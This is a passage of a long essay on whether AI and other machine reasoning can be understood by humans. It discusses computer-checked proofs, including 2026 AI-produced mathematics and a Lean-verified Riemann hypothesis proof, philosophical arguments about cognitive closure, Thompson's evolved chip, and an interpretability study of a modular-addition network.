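In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer had changed what a proof is. He held that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check all of it. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem. Mathematicians accepted it because they trusted the machine and its program, and that trust rested on experience, as in an experiment. So either Appel and Haken had not proved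 the theorem, or mathematicians now meant something different by "proof". Tymoczko thought they had proved it, and he accepted the change in meaning.

Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom, Simon, is a genius. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way. Later he starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check, and his colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in an argument. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer has the same form. It may be more sensible, because people have good evidence that computers are reliable, but this evidence does not come from mathematics.

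Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that being surveyable lets people recognize a proof but is not part of what makes it one, and that they can find new ways of recognizing proofs without changing the concept. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980) that mathematicians had always relied on experience, because anyone who accepts a long calculation trusts whoever did it. E. R. Swart added in *The Philosophical Implications of the Four-Color Problem* (1980) that people get tired and make mistakes, so a computer may check a long proof more reliably.

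Kempe's mistake supports these replies, since his proof was short enough to read and yet nobody noticed the error for eleven years. Teller also seems right that a proof is still a proof when it is too long to read. But Tymoczko's critics do not refute his observation that people could now know a theorem was true, and have very good grounds for it, without anybody having followed the argument.

Later work made the proof safer to trust but not much easier to read. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues shortened the list to 633 arrangements but still needed a computer to check them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof that Coq, a proof-checking program, could verify.

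### How a checked proof gives certainty without understanding

Lean, the program behind the results of 2026, does the same job as Coq. A person or another program writes a proof as a series of very small steps, and a core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Suppose one line is "this number is a multiple of 4," another is "every multiple of 4 is even," and a third is "this number is even." To accept the third line, the kernel only has to match the words in the three lines. It would still accept that line if someone replaced "multiple of 4" with "blip" and "even" with "blop" throughout.

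If the kernel accepts every step, the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions. Nobody has to know why the steps are there or how anyone thought of them. People still have to understand the statement of the theorem, because the kernel does not check whether that statement is the one they care about.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, mostly the work of an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the claimed results cover roughly 9% of them. The claimed result was a complete solution for 63% of these 372 problems and a solution of special cases for another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean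 proof.

One of the manuscripts shows how little of a proof a reader needs to understand to believe the theorem. Mathematicians want to know where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have two coordinates, and the model's paper proves that the function has no zeros whose first coordinate, the real part, is greater than 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved this would win an instant Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement of the theorem takes only nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A number theorist who checks those nine lines and runs Lean has excellent grounds for believing the theorem without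 reading the 199 pages.

For results without a Lean proof, readers who cannot follow the manuscripts are in much the same position as Simon's colleagues. Mint cites Retraction Watch's finding that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day, because a sign error in one also affected two others, and revised 14 more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are more than half of the total.

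Many of the manuscripts are also badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes how a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that "it would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work, Infobae reports. Bad writing can stop people from following a proof, but an editor can fix it, so it is weak evidence that the underlying mathematics is alien.

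A paper published with a checked proof may not explain the same argument as the proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found that they did not correspond. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen still expects the Lean code to contain a correct solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If so, someone could understand every line of the paper and still not understand the proof that Lean checked.

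People sometimes cannot follow a machine's work because a company has withheld it, which is not evidence about how the machine thinks. OpenAI claims to have a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. It has kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them. Only ten of the October results came with a summary of the model's reasoning.

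### The Riemann hypothesis

In the largest case, in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no full proof for people to read. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several newspapers repeated his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version, which was a joke, and that he apologised for it.

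It took about a day to check. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four things that volunteers established:

- Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined, is the right one.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found by running it themselves.
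- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several separately written checkers accept the proof.

Sutherland's log also records that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This means nobody slipped in an extra assumption.

Dozens of people running the same code and comparing results does look like the repetition of an experiment, as Tymoczko would have expected. But it is very different from accepting a result because "Simon says", since anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check without trusting Claude or Alpöge. The episode also shows a way round Wiener's problem that he did not consider. One machine criticised another's work in a day, whereas he assumed that criticism has to wait for human understanding. This was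 possible because mathematicians can write down exactly what would count as success, which the owner of a bottle factory or a government preparing for war usually cannot do.

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was delighted that someone had settled the Riemann Hypothesis but told reporters that no human yet fully understood the proof. Alpöge does not claim to fully understand it either. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved the day after the check. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

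Mathematicians disagree about how much it matters if nobody understands a correct proof. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, discovered in October that one of OpenAI's proofs had settled a question related to his research. According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, he thinks this is good for mathematics in a narrow sense, but he does not know whether anyone understands the proof even now. His supervisor, Ana Caraiani, believes that mathematicians need to know why an answer is right as well as what it is. Marcus du Sautoy was more cheerful. AI had helped him settle a conjecture after 40 years of work, and he thought he would probably have died without knowing the answer if he had not had its help.

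The Riemann proof is hard for people to follow partly because it is so long. At ten seconds a line, reading its 17 million lines of code would take about sixteen years of eight-hour days. But formal proofs are usually longer than human ones, so a person may have to read far less than that. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that the ratio between the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor. Nobody can calculate it for this proof until a version for human readers exists.

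It is less clear whether people lack the concepts. Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of its techniques does not work for whole numbers, so he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. A mathematician can at least understand this plan, and Caraiani regards the proof as largely a victory for human mathematics, since it draws on structures that people had built. However, the communities that checked the proof expect it to contain new ideas that still need explaining, according to their statement, which appears in full in ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). By 22 November Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, had published a draft explanation for his colleagues. If they can follow it, or a better one, with the concepts they already have, they lacked only an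 explanation.

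## Whether some thinking lies beyond human understanding in principle

If some machine thinking is beyond human understanding in principle, nobody could ever work through it and explain it to others, as mathematicians may yet do with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There are serious arguments for and against the possibility of such thinking, but most of the people who made them had consciousness, physics or foreign languages in mind, not machines.

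### Concepts that a mind cannot form

Nobody can teach physics to a monkey. More patience would not help, because a monkey presumably cannot form the concept of an electron. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), calls this cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. McGinn thinks that people may be in the monkey's position about some things:

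1. Minds are products of biology, and each kind has its own ways of forming concepts.
2. One kind of mind can be closed to something real that another kind can grasp, as monkeys are to electrons.
3. Human minds are one kind among others, and nothing guarantees that their concepts can reach everything real.
4. So there may be true explanations that no human being could ever understand.

Being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to understand the answer. McGinn makes this point in reply to the objection that people can at least ask the questions they fail to answer, whereas a monkey never wonders about electrons. He imagines a mind that forms ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could watch water freeze and be puzzled, but it would stay puzzled because it could never form the idea of a molecule. The example is invented, though, and the only real creatures McGinn suggests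 are often in this position are children, who usually grow out of it.

The conclusion is only that closure is possible, as McGinn admits, so he also tries to establish an actual case. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but he concludes that people cannot find it through introspection or by studying the brain. Introspection shows people their conscious states but not how those states depend on the brain. The senses show things laid out in space, and he cannot imagine any spatial feature of the brain that would make consciousness less mysterious. Scientists can also infer things they cannot perceive, as when they arrived at molecules by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. But McGinn thinks that people who start from physical observations will only ever infer what they need to explain those observations, and they do not need consciousness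 for that.

Demircioğlu objects in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* that McGinn's reasons for thinking people cannot solve the problem of consciousness conflict with his claim that it has a natural solution. If nothing scientists could observe, or infer from what they observe, would ever explain consciousness, it is hard to say in what sense the missing property is natural. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, calls cognitive closure an intuition rather than an argument and thinks it fits badly with intellectual history. McGinn himself gives a good example when he concedes that the philosopher John Locke now seems to have been wrong to believe that the true science of matter would always be beyond people.

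Vlerick and Boudry (2017) list Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Thomas Nagel among those who, like McGinn, have argued for closure. *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, a review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, suggests that not being smart enough for a problem may be the same as being "smart in the wrong way". McGinn's position is closer to the second description. He writes that people's descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still fail if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that thought about brains as people think about numbers, without relying on either, might find the problem easy.

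### Processes that have no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram's argument is about what people can foresee. An astronomer who knows how two bodies are moving around each other can use a formula to find their positions in a thousand years, without working out every day in between. Pollack's *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity* explains that Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut. The only way to find out what such a process will do is to go through all its steps.

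One of Wolfram's examples is rule 30, which is a cellular automaton, a row of black or white cells that all update together by a fixed rule. To find a cell's next colour, one looks at the cell and its right-hand neighbour. If both are white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell develops like this:

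| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. There is apparently no way to find the middle cell's colour after a million steps except to run all million. Under a simpler rule, a cell turns black whenever it or either neighbour is black. The black stretch then grows by one cell at each end every step, so one can calculate immediately that it will be 2,000,001 cells long after a million steps.

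Applied to machines, Wolfram's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as any others. Wolfram calls this the Principle of Computational Equivalence.
2. So human brains, and the computers people build, are no more sophisticated than such a process.
3. So people cannot in general get ahead of it and have to go through its steps to learn the outcome.
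4. Some machine thinking is a process of this kind.
5. So people cannot foresee where that thinking will lead without running it.

The first premise is a bold generalisation. Wolfram bases it on the simple programs he has explored, many of which behave in surprisingly complicated ways, and he claims increasing evidence for it rather than a proof. It is also hard to show that any particular process is irreducible, because people may have missed a shortcut.

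The principle explains Wolfram's unusual use of the term "alien intelligence". If the computations in a storm are as sophisticated as those in a brain, he sees no abstract difference between the two. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), he therefore counts the weather and the swirling patterns in a fluid as alien intelligences. He says scientists translate what these systems do into a story people can follow, and engineers use it for human purposes. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2018), he guessed that AI would be the first unfamiliar kind of intelligence people got used to, and that they would then start to notice the others.

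This use of the term is too broad to tell us much about machines. Martin meant machines that did particular jobs better than people, whereas a storm has no job to do. Wolfram agrees that we have no obvious way to attribute purposes or intentions to the weather.

Irreducibility limits prediction much more clearly than it limits understanding. A child who has learned rule 30 can explain why any cell in the table is black or white, but people don't know a general reason why the middle column comes out as it does. If there is no such reason, people aren't missing anything, and a far more intelligent being would understand the column no better than they do.

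Wolfram also holds that an irreducible process always contains some regularities. Rule 30 has one at its left edge. Counting from the leftmost black cell, the first three cells are 1, 1, 0 at every step from the second onwards, and the fourth alternates, with 0 at even-numbered steps and 1 at odd-numbered ones. The fourth cell alternates because its new value depends on the second, third and fourth cells of the previous step. The second and third are always 1 and 0, and in that case the rule flips the fourth. So anyone can predict that the fourth cell will be 0 after a million steps without running the rule.

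Wolfram, like McGinn, thinks human understanding has limits, but his argument concerns the size of a mind, while McGinn's concerns how it forms concepts. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram points out that artificial neural networks seem to have gained new abilities as they passed certain sizes. A summary in the Wolfram Institute's *Institute Output* makes the same comparison with animals. A cat, with around 100 million neurons, does not seem capable of the kind of language people have with 100 billion, so Wolfram asks what might become possible with 100 trillion. He told the podcast host Brian Keating that there is behaviour human minds "can't really wrap themselves around".

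### Pencil, paper and enough time

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that people can understand anything that has an explanation. The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers him in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the passage at length.

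Deutsch starts from the idea of a universal computer. As Quanta Magazine (2015) explains, Alan Turing argued in 1937 that one programmable machine could carry out any step-by-step procedure whatsoever, provided that it had enough memory and time. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can do the same by following the instructions one at a time. Deutsch set out most of his argument to the writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*:

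1. Explanations consist of information, so understanding one is a way of processing information.
2. Physical things can process information in only one basic way, which is the way Turing described.
3. Human brains are universal, so they can do any such processing if they have enough memory and time.
4. People can add memory and speed with writing, computers and perhaps one day implants.
5. So people can understand anything that any other mind can understand.

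Deutsch's second argument is against the view that other minds might have special concepts that no amount of memory or speed would supply. He writes that this view amounts to saying the world is not explicable, which is like appealing to the supernatural. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Naval (2023), he said the same about the idea of a way of creating knowledge more powerful than the human way.

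This second argument does not work against McGinn, who insists that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation and denies only that people can reach it. Deutsch can rule out an explanation that no human could find only by assuming that humans can find every explanation, which is what he needs to prove.

The history of physics gives him better support. Physicists have learned to think about very small and very fast things, partly by inventing new concepts. Harris objects that evolution did not prepare people for this, and that their success so far was a happy accident that may not continue. But the success has lasted so long that an accident seems unlikely.

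### From carrying out the steps to understanding them

Even if people can carry out any computation, they may not understand it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules that he can read. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes back sensible answers in Chinese. Searle was arguing about whether computers understand anything, but the example also bears on Deutsch's argument, because the man carries out every step and still does not understand Chinese. Someone who worked through a neural network's calculations by hand would be in a similar position.

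Some philosophers reply to Searle that the man and his rule book together understand Chinese, even though the man alone does not. This reply doesn't help Deutsch, whose argument requires the person himself to understand. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I", but one reader discussing his views argued that any extra understanding would then belong to Einstein and the pencil together. Unlike the man in Searle's room, though, Einstein took the important results back into his own head and could reason further with them.

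Another reader defended Deutsch by pointing out that he distinguishes computing from explaining. In *David Deutsch*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, although nothing about his brain prevents him. The man in Searle's room could likewise put down the rule book and study Chinese. His brain would then process the language itself instead of following instructions about it.

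But universality guarantees only that a person can follow the instructions, not that study could change a human brain so that it performed any computation for itself. A third reader noted that people cannot wipe and reload their brains, so some built-in structure might limit them permanently. Deutsch replied to Patel that every part of a brain is a physical device that computes which signals to send. If a person lacked the part needed for some concept, engineers could in principle build an artificial one that did the same job.

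### Memory, lifespan and better brains

Deutsch accepts that memory and time are limited, and that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. According to Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch thinks a real computer falls short of a universal one only because its memory is finite and it will eventually break down. He adds that people do not run into these limits in ordinary use.

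A person working with pencil and paper would soon run into practical limits. A neural network with a billion weights, which is small for a language model, does roughly a billion multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. At ten seconds per multiplication and eight hours a day, a person would need about 950 years to produce one. A computer can do it in a fraction of a second, but the person using it, like somebody standing outside Searle's room, gets the answer without being any closer to understanding it.

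Deutsch's argument depends on people improving their brains as well as their tools. He thinks that whenever somebody built a machine faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand human memory and speed so easily. One contributor to the online discussion thought that a limit on quantity amounts to a limit on kind, since a mind with finite memory can only consider theories up to a certain size.

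Another contributor accepted that he might come to understand anything if engineers slowly extended his brain. But he doubted that this later self could explain everything to his present self, just as he could not explain to his kindergarten self what group theory, a branch of algebra, implies for semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols but would not know why he was doing it.

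Harris asked Deutsch whether people below some level of intelligence must be unable to grasp certain facts, even if computation is universal. Deutsch replied that culture matters more. He said that for most of their history humans could have done science but did not. He also guessed that surgeons with fine enough tools could give even a chimpanzee the ability to create explanations.

That last suggestion makes Deutsch's conclusion much weaker. By that standard, a chimpanzee could understand almost anything, because somebody could rebuild its brain, even though no chimpanzee alive today will ever understand physics. Deutsch may well be right that some altered or extended person could understand any explanation, but he has not shown that people with their current brains could, however good their tools and teachers.

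### Thought that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) asked what could ever lead people to conclude that another being thinks in a wholly foreign way. He was replying to scholars who held that different cultures or scientific traditions divide up the world with incompatible sets of concepts. One of them, the linguist Benjamin Whorf, claimed that the outlook built into the Hopi language was so foreign that nobody could match it to English. Davidson noted that Whorf then used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant.

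His argument, which he made about speakers of a language, can be set out in five steps:

1. People can credit a being with complex thoughts only if they can interpret what it says.
2. To start interpreting it, they have to assume that it is right about most things, as they see them.
3. So any being they can interpret shares most of its beliefs with them and is not wholly foreign.
4. If they cannot interpret it at all, they have no good reason to think that it is speaking or has complex thoughts.
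5. So they could never have good grounds for saying that something thinks, but in a wholly foreign way.

Davidson supports the second step with an example about sailing boats. Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. If a friend with good eyesight and a clear view looks at a ketch and admires the "yawl", he is probably using the word differently, not misjudging the position of the mast. The listener works this out by assuming that the friend sees roughly what everyone else sees. Davidson calls this assumption charity and thinks interpreters must make it, because they could not begin without it.

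Someone might argue that a chain of translations could connect English to a wholly foreign language. Perhaps English speakers could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how the English speakers would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If a Saturnian seemed to say so, the English speakers would have to wonder whether they had understood correctly.

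The argument is persuasive about what people could have grounds to say, but less so about what could exist. A monkey at a physics lecture cannot recognise that the lecture expresses complex thoughts, but the lecturer is still thinking. McGinn similarly says that a property is no less real because some mind cannot grasp it. Davidson would not accept that such thoughts might exist unrecognised. He argues that a wholly foreign set of concepts would have to be largely true but untranslatable, and that nobody understands what it means for sentences in a language to be true independently of translating them. His argument assumes that a concept makes sense only if people could apply it, which is close to what McGinn denies.

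Davidson allows that translation can be partial, because a language may contain words that match nothing in another. He thinks people can say clearly where translation breaks down as long as they can translate most of the rest. He adds that they would not have to say that the two sides had different concepts rather than different beliefs. But this only affects how people describe the difference, not how large it is. People hold a vast number of ordinary beliefs about such things as rain, furniture and small numbers. A being could share nearly all of them and still have a large body of thought on some specialised subject that no human could put into words.

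### What the arguments would show about machines

If McGinn is right about closure, a machine could have concepts that no human could form. This would not mean that any existing machine has them, or that a machine would gain them by becoming more capable. McGinn thinks that how a mind forms concepts matters more than its general intelligence, so a machine might be faster and better than people at every task while using only concepts they could learn. Showing that people were closed to a machine's thinking would require evidence that it formed concepts in a way they could not follow even with teaching.

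If some machine thinking is irreducible, as Wolfram's argument suggests, nobody can foresee everything the machine will do, including its designers. Other machines can't either, unless they run the same steps faster. This limit supports Wiener's worry that people may find out too late, but not Lemley's claim that nobody can understand the machine, because people may still be able to explain what it did afterwards. Some of the machine's behavior is also still predictable. People cannot foresee each move KataGo will play, but they can be fairly sure it will beat an amateur who plays normally.

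If Deutsch's argument works, people could understand any machine's thinking by extending their brains enough. That does little to help someone who has to decide this year whether to trust a machine. The machine's thinking could still be too fast or too long to follow, or come without explanations, and so remain beyond people for generations. Those who finally extended their brains enough to understand it might be unable to explain it to anyone else.

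If Davidson is right, nobody could have good grounds for calling a machine's thinking wholly alien. Language models are not wholly alien, since people can interpret most of what they write. The Riemann proof fits his picture of a local breakdown, because mathematicians understand the statement it proves and the definitions it uses but cannot yet follow much of the reasoning in between. KataGo is a harder case because it has no language to translate. Davidson would probably not credit it with complex thoughts at all, but its success at Go does not depend on whether what it does counts as thinking.

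None of this would show how much of a machine's thinking is foreign to people, or whether they could learn the foreign part. Researchers have taught grandmasters some chess concepts found inside a machine, so a concept can be new to the best human experts and still be learnable.

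## How trained and evolved systems compute inside

Researchers have looked inside a few machines to learn how they work, which general arguments about minds cannot settle. The machines include a chip that someone bred in much the way Martin hoped for, a small neural network that does clock arithmetic, and Anthropic's language model Claude. Their methods varied in strangeness, and people came to understand some much better than others.

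### Thompson's chip

The first circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip had to tell two tones apart. Its maker, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, tested every candidate on the real hardware instead of in a simulation. The input was a signal that switched on and off either 1,000 or 10,000 times a second (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). The output had to settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

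An engineer with a clock could easily tell the two tones apart by timing how long the signal takes to repeat. Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no parts from outside the chip, and limited it to a corner of the chip with 100 cells. Each cell passes on a signal in less than five billionths of a second. One cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long, and many people thought the task would be impossible.

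Thompson used the same procedure that filled the delivery van. A string of 1,800 digits determined what each cell did and which of its neighbours it took signals from. His program started with 50 random strings and played the circuit each one produced five bursts of each tone in random order. It scored each circuit on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Each test took five seconds, so testing 5,000 generations required about two weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

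The best of the random strings produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. By generation 2,550, it was producing waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and he took his final circuit from generation 5,000. It switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed.

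To find the cells that mattered, Thompson then wrote a program that held cells at a constant value, one after another, and left each one that way if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connected path through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant, in one case much less well. He concluded that they were influencing their neighbours by some means other than the normal wiring, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetically.

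The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. During evolution, the chip's temperature had stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output began to flicker. The circuit worked less well on another chip of the same type. Even on the original chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7% when he moved it to a different group of cells. Another circuit from the same population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

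Engineers normally prevent all of this by dividing a circuit into parts, limiting how the parts can interact and treating each component as a switch that is either on or off. Each component is a group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, and it behaves like a switch only if the designer follows certain rules. Thompson's program did not follow these rules because it evaluated circuits only by their output. The result clearly differs from what a person would design. Thompson also thought it used much less of the chip than a human design would, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

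In *Creatures from primordial silicone*, the journalist Clive Davidson described a similar circuit that could distinguish the spoken words "go" and "stop", and reported that Thompson did not know how it worked. Martin had this sort of machine in mind, and for a while nobody could explain it.

### How far the analysis got

Thompson later studied the tone circuit again with his colleague Paul Layzell, measuring its internal voltages, monitoring its power consumption and observing how it responded to interference. They found that the circuit can respond correctly to a single pulse, so it does not need to count cycles. Each pulse lasts 500 millionths of a second for the slow tone and 50 millionths for the fast one. The output is correct within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ends.

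It was unclear how the circuit could respond to the length of the pulse, because it appeared to do nothing while the pulse lasted. Its components settled at fixed values almost as soon as the input came on, and stayed there. Thompson and Layzell suspected that very short signals might still be circulating, so they built a detector for them on the chip, but it found none. Power consumption also fell to its resting level.

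Thompson and Layzell explained most of what happens next. When the pulse ends, one part of the circuit briefly oscillates, in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted. Two other parts turn this difference in oscillation into a steady output, and Thompson and Layzell could reproduce the behaviour of those two parts in a simulation. They also accounted for the cells that had seemed unconnected. These lay on or beside the routes that signals took between the parts, and interfering with them had much the same effect as changing the signals' travel time, which has to be just right.

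They could not find out how the first part retained any trace of the pulse's length. They guessed that some unintended capacitance, a small store of electric charge in the chip, slowly filled or emptied during the pulse. They could not confirm this, because the whole circuit failed both in simulation and when they rebuilt it from separate components. Measuring a signal inside the chip sometimes stopped the circuit from working too.

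Robotics researcher Inman Harvey's view that people cannot analyse evolved robots at all looks too pessimistic for this circuit. Thompson and Layzell explained much of it using ordinary ideas such as delay and oscillation, and their guess about the rest also relied on ideas familiar to engineers. There is no sign that a full explanation would need a new concept. Still, the circuit had only 32 cells, and the person who made it could not fully explain it. Layzell had similar trouble when he and Jon Bird later evolved circuits to produce a regular oscillation. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), they reported that even the designs that kept to the rules were often impenetrable.

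A partial explanation can still answer a practical question. Anyone using the tone circuit would worry that it might work for months and then suddenly fail, which a five-second test could not rule out. Thompson and Layzell found that every pulse resets all the components to the same state, so problems are very unlikely to build up over time. They established this without knowing how the circuit measures the pulse.

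### A network that adds with angles

A neural network is easier to examine than Thompson's chip in one respect. Its behaviour follows from its weights, which researchers can copy, read and change, whereas the chip's behaviour also depended on the temperature of the room.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small network performs addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. If the total is 113 or more, one subtracts 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network was a transformer, the type that language models use, but it had only one layer, while large models have dozens.

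The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got these pairs right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this kind of late improvement *grokking*. Memorised answers could not help with pairs the network had not been trained on, so it must have learned a general method.

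The method turns numbers into angles. It works like a dial with 113 equally spaced marks, on which adding 1 to a number moves the pointer forward 14 marks. The number 50 moves it 700 marks, which is six full turns and 22 marks, or an angle of 70.1°. The number 80 moves it 1,120 marks, which is 10 marks short of ten full turns, or −31.9°. The two angles add up to 38.2°. The number 17, which is 50 + 80 − 113, moves the pointer 238 marks, or two full turns and 12 marks, which is also 38.2°. Full turns don't change where the pointer ends up, so the dial subtracts 113 automatically.

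The network does not store the angles themselves but their cosines and sines, which are the two coordinates of the pointer's tip. For 50, these are 0.34 and 0.94. For 80, they are 0.85 and −0.53. The network combines them using two identities from school trigonometry, where A and B are the two angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.62

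These are the coordinates of a pointer at 38.2°. The network now has to turn them back into a number, which it does by giving every possible answer from 0 to 112 a score. If C is the angle for a possible answer, its score on this dial is:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C

The score is 1 if the answer's pointer lines up exactly with the sum's, 0 if the two are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The answer 17 scores 1, but 9 and 25 are only one mark away on this dial and score 0.998, so a slight error in the calculation could make one of them score highest.

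The network avoids this problem by using five dials, on which adding 1 moves the pointers by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks. Numbers that are close together on one dial are usually far apart on another. The network adds up each answer's scores from all five dials and outputs the answer with the highest total.

| Marks per step | Answer 17 | 9 or 25 | 16 or 18 | 1 or 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
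| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.37 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.69 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.97 | −0.65 |
| Total, before rounding | 5.00 | 1.40 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

The total peaks at 17 because a cosine can never exceed 1, and 17 scores 1 on every dial. No other number scores 1 on any dial, because 113 is prime and so each number has its own mark on each dial. The next-highest totals belong to 1 and 33, which score high on three dials but low enough on the other two to leave their totals far below that of 17. The table counts all the dials equally, whereas the real network gives some more weight than others, but 17 would have the highest total with any positive weights.

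Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network worked this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores, and replacing the scores with that sum reduced the error on unseen pairs. When they removed the five key frequencies, which correspond to the five dials, the network did no better than chance. When they removed the other frequencies, it did slightly better than before. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicates the result, and *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) concludes that the explanation satisfies a set of formal axioms.

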